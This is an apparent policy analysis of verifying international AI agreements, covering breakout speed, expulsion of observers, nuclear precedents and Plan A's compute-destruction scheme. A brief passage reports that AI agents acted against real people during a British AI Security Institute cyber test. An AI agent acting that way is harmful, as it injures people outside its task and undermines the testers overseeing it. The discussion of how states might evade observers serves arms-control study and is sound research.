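The result depends heavily on the fivefold figure. Gan assumes a smaller effect, with a tenfold increase in compute making research only about 3.2 times as fast. The next table applies both assumptions to an explosion that would have lasted a year.

| Year of breakout | Compute compared with 2030 | Five times as fast per tenfold increase | 3.2 times as fast per tenfold increase |
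|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 37 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4 days |

Even on the slower assumption, a breakout in 2040 would take less than a working week. If inspectors noticed it on the first day, their governments would have about three days to decide and act. On the faster assumption, other governments might have only until the next morning to respond to an expulsion in the evening. Davidson thinks that a detection delay of several days could be fatal to the agreement, and doubts that governments could make detection both fast and reliable against a state using millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in it.

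If a breakout could be this quick, each government would also have more reason to fear one by its rival and would be tempted to start its own first. In Bas and Coe's model of nuclear crises, the same fear leads states to attack early, but nuclear rivals usually have months or years to gather evidence.

In these calculations, the danger comes from letting compute grow while software does not improve. Davidson therefore leans towards having governments limit chips and factories while letting software advance slowly, which would make a later breakout slower. This approach has two drawbacks. Small hidden projects can use leaked algorithms more easily than they can acquire a large data centre, and larger models with readable reasoning may be safer than smaller ones built on more advanced methods.

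### Reasons to expect a slower breakout

AI systems that do research may still have to wait for experiments. A new training method is only an idea until someone tests it, and the tests use the same scarce chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

*(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45*

If AI multiplied the labour tenfold but the number of chips stayed the same, progress would be only about 3.5 times as fast. Tadepalli also argues that extra compute explains much of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. METR attributed 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI itself, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for the growth in research compute.

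Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts part of this argument. Progress at Anthropic had already become about twice as fast without a shortage of compute, which counts against the strongest claims that compute would hold it back, though a shortage might still appear later. Davidson considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable", but automating AI research would probably make progress two to three times as fast even without one. At that rate, a year's progress would take four to six months, which is close to Gan's figures and much longer than a day.

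But a limit on compute protects other governments least after a long pause in which everyone has built data centres, because the chips needed for the research would already be there. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson warns that the extra compute could even allow an intelligence explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

The time it takes to build a data centre matters in much the same way. A state that needed more compute would have to find chips and power and put up buildings, probably in view of satellites. A state that already owned large data centres could break out without waiting for construction, just as North Korea did not have to wait for its fuel rods to cool in 2003.

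A short lead also seems unlikely to be decisive. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower breaks out at the start of the pause and overtakes the leader's frozen model, while the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. The leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The follower's breakout would be decisive only if it could use its temporary lead against the leader, for example by disabling its data centres. AI Frontiers adds that laboratories leak information through employees who change jobs and through spies and hackers, so a country that raced ahead might soon have a rival using the same methods.

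These doubts apply less to Davidson's shortest estimates. A lead of a few months gives a rival time to restart or steal, but it would have little time for either if superintelligence arrived within a week of the breakout.

### The pace before any breakout

Measurements of current progress can show how quickly a lead might become important, although they describe laboratories working normally. One common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

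METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people took on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

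Models perform less impressively at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons derived from METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the derived horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Models also remain weaker at judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the results useful. Choosing what to study is a large part of research, so this weakness could hold back an intelligence explosion for a while.

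AI laboratories already use AI in their own research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

Kaplan writes that better algorithms, rather than larger training runs, have dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years, while compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Laboratories need chips to discover which algorithms work. But inspectors could learn only a limited amount by counting chips, because a laboratory with the same number as last year may be able to train a much better model.

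The nuclear cases suggest how far AI might advance while governments deliberated. In 2003 the Security Council expressed its concern 118 days after North Korea's announcement. At METR's current rate, AI's time horizon would slightly more than double in that time. The IAEA Board took about 14 months to refer Iran's suspension of cooperation to the Council, long enough for the time horizon to grow fifteenfold even without a breakout.

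## Would the expulsion of AI observers have a clear meaning?

If a state expelled foreign observers from its AI laboratories, other governments would have little time to work out which of several plausible explanations was right. The closest real events so far have not turned out to be breakouts. In September 2026 the White House asked two American companies to withhold new models from British government testers, and it reportedly dropped the request within three weeks. A state could also make prohibited progress without expelling anyone, by finding better algorithms or working at a site that observers never visit.

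### When outside testers lost access

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, often before release, but only if the companies agree. In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits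 Times, 2026).

The US government had gone further in June, when it barred foreign nationals from using two other new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 two weeks later. Officials were worried because Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws.

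Suppose the British testers had been Chinese inspectors working under a treaty. China would have seen the US government close off the most capable American models, which is also how a breakout might begin. China would have been right to conclude that the models were unusually capable, but wrong to conclude that the United States was racing for a decisive lead.

Other testers have lost time instead of access. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers said they now had days to study a model before its release, where they once had weeks. Companies were hurrying to market, and thorough tests had become expensive to run. In a blogger's list of published testing periods, miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, while the British institute had three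 working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. But the list also includes a six-day test from September 2024, so short periods are not new.

Observers may even stop work because of their own mistakes. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and was ready to resume most of its work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

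Access has also grown in some cases. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. All these testers were allies or private groups that companies had invited in, so the cases are weak evidence of how often a state would expel a rival's inspectors. But they suggest that access can shrink for ordinary reasons while AI is advancing fast.

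### Reasons other than breakout

The most obvious innocent motive for expelling observers is to protect trade secrets, since an observer from a rival country could carry a laboratory's training methods home. Such a state should still accept checks that reveal no methods. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one such check on a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google and an outside evaluator, AVERI, approved the testing code together. The model's weights and AVERI's questions then went, encrypted, into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents even from the operator. AVERI graded the answers without seeing the weights, and Google did not see the questions. A state that refused even this check would look more suspicious, but accepting it would be only mildly reassuring, because the test covers a declared model and could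 not reveal a second one in training.

If the army uses the same data centre as a company, the state may close part of the building to observers to protect military work. Other governments should then ask how many chips are in the closed part. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips completed a large training run in 29 days. If the state closed off 5 per cent of them, those 5,000 chips would need about 19 months for the same run. The need to protect military work could therefore explain closing a small area, but it would be hard to justify closing the whole site for that reason.

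A host responding to a spying scandal would be expected to remove particular people, name them, describe what they took and admit replacements quickly. The accusation might well be true, since the CIA did infiltrate inspection teams in Iraq. Even so, a state that wanted a few unwatched months could invent a scandal and then argue over every replacement. A host would be easier to believe if it left cameras and chip-use records running until the replacements arrived.

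A new government may expel observers only because it dislikes its predecessor's agreement, as President Trump disliked the nuclear deal with Iran. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a broken rule but cannot give a state reasons to keep accepting the rules as its leaders and relative power change. Friedman notes that the designers of Plan A, the proposal he criticises, saw a roughly 48 per cent chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. That is about 6 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly. An election promise to leave the agreement would support the political explanation, particularly if the new leaders gave notice and let observers stay until the notice period ended. Moving chips or researchers before the announcement would count against it.

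Retaliation usually follows soon after the event that provoked it. Iran shut down monitoring devices on the day of the IAEA's censure in 2022, and Russia cited American support for Ukraine when it suspended New START. If a state removed observers from its AI laboratories because of new tariffs, it would probably also cut other cooperation and state its conditions for readmitting them. It might also let observers from countries outside the dispute stay. But a state planning a breakout could wait for a convenient quarrel, so timing alone is weak evidence of motive.

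Even if each of these motives is rare, together they could account for most expulsions. Suppose that each of the five has a 2 per cent chance of ending access in a given year, and that a breakout, which always begins with an expulsion, has a 1 per cent chance. In 1,000 years of such agreements, there would be about 95 innocent expulsions and 10 breakouts, so fewer than one expulsion in ten would begin a breakout. The figures are invented, but the proportion would stay low unless breakouts were much more common than any single innocent cause.

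### Monitoring, secrecy and doubt

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks monitoring itself could make expulsions more likely. He considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare every large training run in advance. To check a declaration, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how fast the state could mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites do national-security work.

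From there the problem feeds back on itself:

1. The host fears espionage and restricts what inspectors can see.
2. The restrictions leave the other government less certain that the host is complying.
3. Politicians and officials who distrust the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter proof.
4. Stricter proof requires more access, which makes the host more afraid of espionage.

AI speeds up the cycle because better analysis can extract more from the same data. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and study them again with next year's models. A host might therefore restrict inspectors' access even though neither its work nor their behaviour had changed.

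Daley explains why AI is awkward to inspect by comparing it with two older technologies. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from outside. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of legitimate commercial secrets. A large AI data centre is as visible as a silo, but its purpose is hard to determine, as with a fermenter. Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that inspectors receive the answer to an agreed question and as little else as possible, and the host can check what they have kept. Daley calls it a conjecture that this can work against a hostile state.

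The proposal for whole-lab inspection, published in AI Frontiers, rests on the opposite view. It argues that giving a rival's auditors wide access would not change much, because AI secrets already leak through job changes, spies and hackers. Researchers also publish papers and discuss breakthroughs on company chat systems, and foreign governments can hide spyware in hardware. If that is right, a rival can already get most of the information that observers would learn.

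If secrets leak anyway, a state gains little secrecy by expelling observers, and other governments should be more suspicious when it gives secrecy as its reason. But if Daley is right, fear of espionage is a natural reason to end access, and an expulsion may only mean that the dispute over access has escalated too far.

Recent behaviour fits Daley's view better. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's study of its research partly to keep it from competitors, and in September the White House would not let even British testers see new models first. This does not prove that the secrets were safe from spies. But governments and companies act as if openness would harm them, and a state that removed observers for this reason would be behaving much as they already do. A rival that receives every work log by right also learns more, at less risk, than one that steals some secrets.

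### Progress with the observers still there

A country could break out without expelling observers if it didn't break a rule they were checking. Most proposed limits apply to training runs above a certain size, but better algorithms can get more from a permitted run. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as one earlier estimate had it, then in about 15 months a run at the legal limit will achieve what now takes a run ten times as large.

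In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Its developers partly credited better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them, according to Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Counting DeepSeek's chips more carefully would not have given them much warning.

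Daley points out that running an existing model for longer can also add real capabilities without a new training run. A reasoning model may take many more steps before it answers, or try several approaches and keep the best. On the chips, this would look much like serving customers, so observers who only looked for large training runs would miss it. Observers with access to the whole laboratory would have a better chance of noticing if they checked, as AI Frontiers proposes, how much compute the company's own AI agents use and how long the agents work unsupervised.

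The work could also happen elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that developers may learn to spread one training run across many data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each. If twenty such sites could work together without losing speed, they would match a single 100,000-chip centre. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. A state that split its training this way would have good reason to keep observers at its best-known laboratory, much as North Korea let inspectors live at Nyongbyon while it very likely developed centrifuges elsewhere.

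Expulsions would also be a weaker signal if some breakouts happened with observers still in place. If this were true of half the breakouts in the last calculation, only five of the 100 expulsions would accompany a breakout, and governments waiting for an expulsion would miss the other five breakouts.

### What outsiders could still see

After the observers left, other governments would still have satellites, trade records, spies and published research. Most of these are better at showing how much a state could do than what it has done.

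| Sign | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | Whether a data centre is running, and roughly how hard | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers |
| Chip production and sales | Roughly how much compute a state could have | How it uses the chips, or how good its algorithms are |
| Construction | New capacity, often before it opens | A change of use inside an existing building |
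| Hiring and staff movements | A change in priorities | Whether the work is succeeding |
| Papers and released models | A minimum level of capability | Anything the state keeps secret |

Construction gives no warning if the state already has enough data centres, and electricity use may not help much either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is hard to tell training from other work by power consumption when a state is trying to hide the difference. Observers who could read the code running on the chips could tell more easily, but they would have been expelled.

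Changes in what companies publish are easy to misread. Chinese companies have released many of their models openly, which lets foreigners test them. If a company stopped, it might be hiding a breakthrough, or it might just want customers to pay. It would be more worrying if a group of senior researchers left for a government project, though they could be working on something harmless.

Several signs together may be stronger evidence than any one of them. Daley expects that a rival could combine power use, satellite images, hiring, publications and chip shipments to estimate a laboratory's development schedule. The prospect of such estimates makes states wary of inspectors, but the same method would help other governments after an expulsion. If customers' service slowed, electricity use stayed high and researchers moved to a guarded site, all in the weeks around the observers' departure, a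 trade dispute would not explain the pattern well. Even then, outsiders would know only that the state was trying something, not how far it had got.

Nuclear tests at least left physical evidence. After the first Soviet explosion in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Even so, some senior American officials did not believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, there will probably be nothing like those filters to detect the first superintelligence. A state may not know when its rival has crossed the threshold, and may take some time to realise that it has crossed the threshold itself.

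### Could rivals see enough to deter a breakout?

This uncertainty has been central to a debate about deterrence since 2025. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and two co-authors proposed that states could deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The threat works only if a government can tell when a rival is making such a bid.

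Arnold doubts that it can. If American officials saw China stockpiling advanced chips, they might sabotage a project meant only to provide cloud computing. If they watched chips and missed a new algorithm, they might act too late. Progress may come in sudden jumps, dozens of teams may share the work, and each side will try to deceive the other. Spying closely enough to follow a rival's research also looks much like stealing it.

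Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, whether or not states adopted MAIM. They note that security at most laboratories is lax and that intelligence agencies would be watching anyway. David Abecassis had argued that moving from fully automated AI research to superintelligence might take only days or weeks, but they say most projections give months to years, which would leave rivals time to act. Abecassis also objects, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, that the red lines for sabotage are unclear and that nobody can monitor them.

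Much of this disagreement is about speed. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* judges that China would probably notice American gains in time if progress takes months to years, but that a large algorithmic breakthrough could take it by surprise. The paper says such a jump would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. Steady progress is easier for a rival to track, but it can still move faster than governments can respond, and the estimates in the previous section ranged from about a year to less than a day.

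Governments would also need strong evidence before they risked acting, and an expulsion would not make it evident that an intelligence explosion was under way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. It suggests they might accept the danger to keep the rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion were evident.

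Hendrycks and Khoja say a state's belligerence will be clear if it protects its AI projects against sabotage and keeps refusing transparency and negotiation while others escalate. That is probably too confident. A state that expects sabotage has good reason to remove foreigners who could map its data centres, even if it is keeping to every limit. Iran similarly says it fears that inspectors' findings would guide the next attack. A more credible threat of sabotage might therefore deter some breakouts, but it would also make an expulsion harder to interpret.

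## Can an agreement make the end of access a usable warning?

An agreement can settle in advance what expelling observers means and what will follow, and it can keep a state further from the prohibited capability when it expels them, though it cannot prevent the expulsion. Governments have tried all of these measures with nuclear weapons. In 2025 Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions on Iran within 31 days despite Russian and Chinese opposition, but inspectors still could not visit the bombed sites. For AI, the most dependable remedy is probably to limit how many chips a state has when the observers leave, because every other remedy needs time to work.

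### A rule that ignores motives

After an expulsion, governments can lose weeks arguing about why it happened. An agreement could make the reason irrelevant by treating any end of access as a violation, with consequences that begin on a known date.

Pierre Goldschmidt headed the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Priority Steps to Strengthen the Nonproliferation Regime*, Goldschmidt (2007) proposed that the Security Council adopt two resolutions before any particular case arose. The first would apply to any state that the IAEA reported for breaking its safeguards agreement. The state would have to suspend enrichment and reprocessing, though it could keep its power stations running, and give inspectors faster access to people, places and original documents. The second would apply if such a state then left the treaty. The Council would treat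 its departure as a threat to international peace, which is the legal condition for binding measures, and the state would have to give up material and equipment it had obtained under safeguards.

Goldschmidt (2018), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, proposed that any notice of withdrawal count as a threat to peace and that the Council meet at once. A state in breach would have 60 days to comply before the Council met to impose sanctions. The five permanent members would also declare that none of them intended to cast the only veto against sanctions on a departing state. But this declaration would not bind them, and the Council would still have to vote on each case, so the plan would not guarantee sanctions.

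Goldschmidt argues that his first resolution would have changed what happened with Iran. When the IAEA reported Iran's secret nuclear work in November 2003, Iran had no working centrifuge plant at Natanz. France, Germany and Britain agreed to delay sending the case to the Security Council in return for a voluntary pause in enrichment, and the Council made no binding demand until December 2006. Goldschmidt believes that by early 2006 nobody could have forced Iran back to its 2003 position.

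Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, wanted the penalties themselves to be automatic. Once the IAEA found a serious breach and the state failed to correct it, the Council would demand compliance in the first week and halt all trade in the third. It would stop commercial flights in the fifth week, impose a blockade in the seventh and take military action in the ninth. If this schedule had started when the IAEA Board referred North Korea to the Council in February 2003, the ninth week would have begun on 9 April, the day the Council actually expressed its "concern".

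*The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”* (Ford 2009) describes Ramberg's timetable and explains why governments are unlikely to accept it. Normally, any of the five permanent members can veto a Council measure. Under an automatic system, all five would have to agree to stop one, and Russia and China have little reason to accept that. The decision would also in effect move to the IAEA Board, which would have to declare the breach. Christopher Ford, an American official who attended the Board's meetings on Iran from 2003, saw the Board take more than three years to report Iran to the Council, and an automatic penalty would have made the Board's arguments fiercer.

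Ford also worries about superficial remedies. Iran usually let inspectors into a secret site once others had discovered it, and then kept the site. Similarly, a state could expel inspectors, work unobserved for eight weeks and readmit them just before the 60 days ran out. A rule would therefore have to require the state to account for those weeks, which is often impossible once inspectors have lost continuity of knowledge.

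Ford supported Goldschmidt's more modest measures, such as extra inspection powers, but did not expect the Council to adopt them. In a later review, Ford wrote that the failure to deter withdrawals was not due to "a lack of ideas". A June 2025 article in Breaking Defense again called for automatic penalties that would apply to every country, and for departing states to keep admitting inspectors until they had met all their obligations.

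The rule would also need a precise list of what counts as ending access. The 27 cameras that Iran removed in 2022 were installed under the 2015 deal, not Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, so a rule about safeguards breaches might not have covered their removal. The list would need an exception for cases like June 2025, when the IAEA withdrew its inspectors because of the bombing.

If governments believed the penalty would be imposed, an expulsion would become more informative. In the earlier illustration, an expulsion meant a 25 per cent chance of a breakout. If the penalty cut the share of non-breakout crises that involve an expulsion from 20 to 5 per cent and changed nothing else, that chance would rise to 57 per cent. In practice, the penalty would probably also discourage some states in breakout from expelling inspectors, and they would try to work in secret instead.

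### Sanctions that nobody could veto

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained the closest thing yet to an automatic penalty. The Security Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran under the deal, and Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto new ones if Iran cheated. Negotiators therefore created "snapback", which Just Security describes as a veto-proof way to restore the old sanctions. Any country in the deal could start a 30-day countdown, after which the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote.

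On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany began the 30-day process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*, they cited "clear and deliberate" violations and important sites that nobody was monitoring any longer. They also offered to use the 30 days to negotiate an extension of their power to restore sanctions, which was due to expire in October.

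No extension followed. When the Council voted on keeping the sanctions lifted, four members were in favour, nine were against and two abstained, according to the United Nations. The proposal needed nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that the sanctions returned on 28 September, along with bans on enrichment and missile development.

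Snapback worked as a way of reaching a decision. Sanctions returned 88 days after Iran's law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, whereas the Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea almost four years after it announced that it would restart its nuclear facilities. But governments had to choose to trigger snapback. Iran had been breaking the deal's limits since 2019, and Britain, France and Germany waited six years, until their right to use snapback was about to expire.

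The procedure has been weaker in practice than on paper. Russia, China and Iran maintain that the restoration of sanctions was invalid and that the Council's authority over the matter ended in October 2025, while the Europeans maintain that all the old sanctions are in force (Security Council Report, 2026). In September 2026 the UN committee that supervises the sanctions had no chair and no panel of experts (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). A week later, Russia and China ended the mandate for independent monitoring of the sanctions (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). By October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor them (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

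Snapback did not restore inspectors' access either. Iran responded to the return of sanctions in September 2025 by moving to suspend the inspection agreement it had signed in Cairo that month. The Europeans could also no longer threaten to restore sanctions if Iran refused to cooperate. They could only offer to lift them, which would require the agreement of Washington and the other permanent members of the Security Council.

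An AI agreement could also have a penalty that takes effect unless the parties act to stop it, but a 30-day wait would be too slow. Under one of the assumptions used earlier, a breakout in 2033 would take 15 days, so it would be over well before the penalty took effect.

### Notice before leaving

Most arms control treaties let a member leave if it gives notice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. The 1991 START treaty, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, required six. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft AI agreement would require twelve months (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

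Notice of withdrawal helps other governments only if observers stay until the notice period ends. An agreement that required this would make a government's motives easier to judge, because one that had merely lost faith in the agreement could give notice and let the observers keep working. Expelling them early would violate the agreement, whatever reason the government gave. The weak point is enforcement. In 2003, North Korea claimed that only one day of its notice period remained, and no one made it wait longer.

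Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, bases the notice period for withdrawal on the time it takes to build a data centre. If a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them, members must be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The shortest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months, but the fastest completed construction of any frontier data centre took around four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. This would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

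Finke's reasoning is meant to protect the country that wants to leave, which an outsider could overtake during a longer notice period. But the remaining countries need a longer period so that they have time to respond, and in the earlier example of an AI breakout the response alone took four months. Construction time is also a poor guide to how quickly a member could break out, because a member may already have large data centres and could start a prohibited training run on the day its notice expired.

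Twelve months would suit the remaining members better, but a government that felt threatened might not wait so long. Finke warns that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little freedom. If the agreement instead ended on a fixed date, developers who expected governments not to renew it could spend the last months preparing to race.

Goldschmidt would rather have some inspections continue after a state leaves the treaty. A comprehensive safeguards agreement lapses when a state withdraws, but an older type of agreement, which covers particular facilities, does not. He wants suppliers to insist on the older type before they export enrichment or reprocessing technology, since a state that has just expelled inspectors is unlikely to sign one. In 2009 the Security Council urged exporters to require something similar, but its resolution was not binding and did not cover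 material and equipment that a state had made itself.

A legal duty would not have got inspectors into Nyongbyon, but it would have deprived North Korea of the argument that leaving the treaty freed it to use its plants as it liked.

### Making the dash longer

All these measures leave the state's technical position unchanged. The 2015 deal with Iran also worked on that, by limiting centrifuges and uranium so that a breakout would take at least a year. Negotiators can find such a target by turning the earlier formula around:

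*breakout time needed = time to detect + time to decide + time to act*

The illustrative 30, 30 and 60 days used earlier add up to a minimum of 120 days. A target of one year leaves eight months for delays and mistakes.

The protection lasts only as long as the limits. In 2018, Goldschmidt expected that by about 2030 Iran would be able to make more than one weapon within a few months, even if everyone kept to the deal. The deal broke down much sooner.

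For AI, the corresponding limit is on compute. Suppose an intelligence explosion would take a year with the chips available in 2030, and other governments need 120 days to respond. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion five times as fast. At that rate, compute can grow only about 4.8-fold before the explosion takes less than 120 days. Gan assumes a weaker effect, with speed rising as the square root of compute, which would allow compute to grow ninefold.

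According to Forethought, compute would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 under Plan A. At that rate, compute would pass the limit after about 12 months on the first assumption and 16 months on the second, and the explosion would then be too fast for a 120-day response.

An agreement can restrict how states use chips without limiting how many they own. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans large training runs and forbids anyone to keep, outside monitored buildings, more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, widely used Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. These rules would make secret work difficult, but the monitored buildings could still hold many chips when the observers left. A limit on the number of chips would lengthen a training run begun after they left. The run in the earlier example, which takes 29 days with 100,000 chips, would take a year with about 8,000.

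Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote Plan A, suggests a milder domestic rule in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. American companies would have to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training. He thinks the rule might slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent and would be fairly easy to check. But a company could reverse the split almost immediately, so the rule would add little to breakout time.

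Davidson also argues for the alternative described earlier, limiting chips and letting software advance slowly, on the grounds that it makes it easier to change course later. Governments could allow more chips at any point, but they would find it very hard to destroy data centres they had already built.

Kokotajlo calls this a "very reasonable" alternative but gives two reasons for preferring Plan A. The first is that governments can destroy a data centre but cannot uninvent an algorithm. The second is that some safety methods may need ten times as much compute, and developers would have enough only if the supply kept growing. The first reason matters only if governments would actually destroy the data centres.

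### Controls that stay behind

Plan A puts the chance that such an agreement would break down or decline seriously within ten years at about 50 per cent, and the chance of a secret project overtaking it at about 20 per cent. These are personal judgements, since there has never been an agreement like it. They differ from the nuclear record, in which five of the seven known cases of prohibited work took place while inspectors still had access. If these judgements are right, an AI agreement should provide for an open collapse at least as carefully as for hidden sites.

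Plan A's answer is mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would be able to disable or destroy the data centres that the other had built since the agreement began, so that a collapse would return both to roughly where they had started. The plan has two ways of doing this, and Kokotajlo recommends using both:

- **Permission codes.** American chips would need a regular encrypted message from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. If the messages stopped, so would the chips.
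- **Exposed locations.** The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada, within reach of the United States.

The locations are a safeguard in case somebody finds a way around the codes. If Chinese troops approached an American data centre in Mongolia, Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy the chips to keep China from getting them. Losing a remote site this way would be less likely to start a world war than a missile strike on Virginia. Canada or Mongolia might refuse, but he thinks some countries would welcome the money and influence from hosting the chips.

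In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi calls Plan A a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the sabotage threat proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Plan A differs from the original idea in that both states would agree in advance to leave themselves open to sabotage, so neither would have to find its own way to sabotage the other.

The first of Davidson's three difficulties is noticing a violation fast enough. Kokotajlo's main reply is that companies would publish the logs of their research data centres as the work happened. Monthly visits from government auditors would leave a company a month to misbehave, whereas rival companies, foreign governments and the public could all read a continuous log. A state could forge the log or switch it off. Switching it off would be equivalent to expelling inspectors and would be obvious immediately, but what it meant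 would be no clearer than with any other expulsion.

The second difficulty is destroying the chips fast enough. A state planning a breakout could secretly disable the permission codes, disrupt its rival's forces and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests banning a country's military from the area around its own data centres. Stopping a breakout would be harder with more countries involved. If Europe reached the frontier, China might be the only country able to reach some of its data centres, so the United States would have to rely on China to stop a European breakout. China and Europe could also break out together, and the United States could not stop them.

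Davidson worries most that a government might choose not to destroy the data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation and so doesn't attack. Here, that expectation would protect the country that broke the agreement. If the United States cheated, China would know that destroying American data centres would lead to the loss of its own. An attack would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by the late 2030s might mean destroying most of the physical economy.

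China would have a further reason to hesitate. Under Plan A, it would own 20 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States would own 35 per cent. Each country would keep a reserve that its rival could not destroy, and the sizes of the two reserves would reflect how much compute each country had before the agreement. If only the reserves survived, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

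Kokotajlo replies that the high cost is deliberate. Governments should not be able to wipe out one another's computers over a tariff dispute, but they would still do it to prevent something worse. He concedes that they might not act if, for example, a new American president announced that superintelligence was now safe to build, and other countries were doubtful but unwilling to wreck their economies. He argues that those countries would then have judged the danger to be fairly small, and that the world would still have gained several years to study the problem.

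The second part of this reply is stronger than the first. Governments sometimes hold back even when they think a danger is serious. In 2003 American officials took North Korea's plutonium seriously but feared that an attack would bring retaliation against Seoul and Tokyo. Also, if nobody destroys the data centres, the world will have far more chips after the extra years, and breakout will be much faster.

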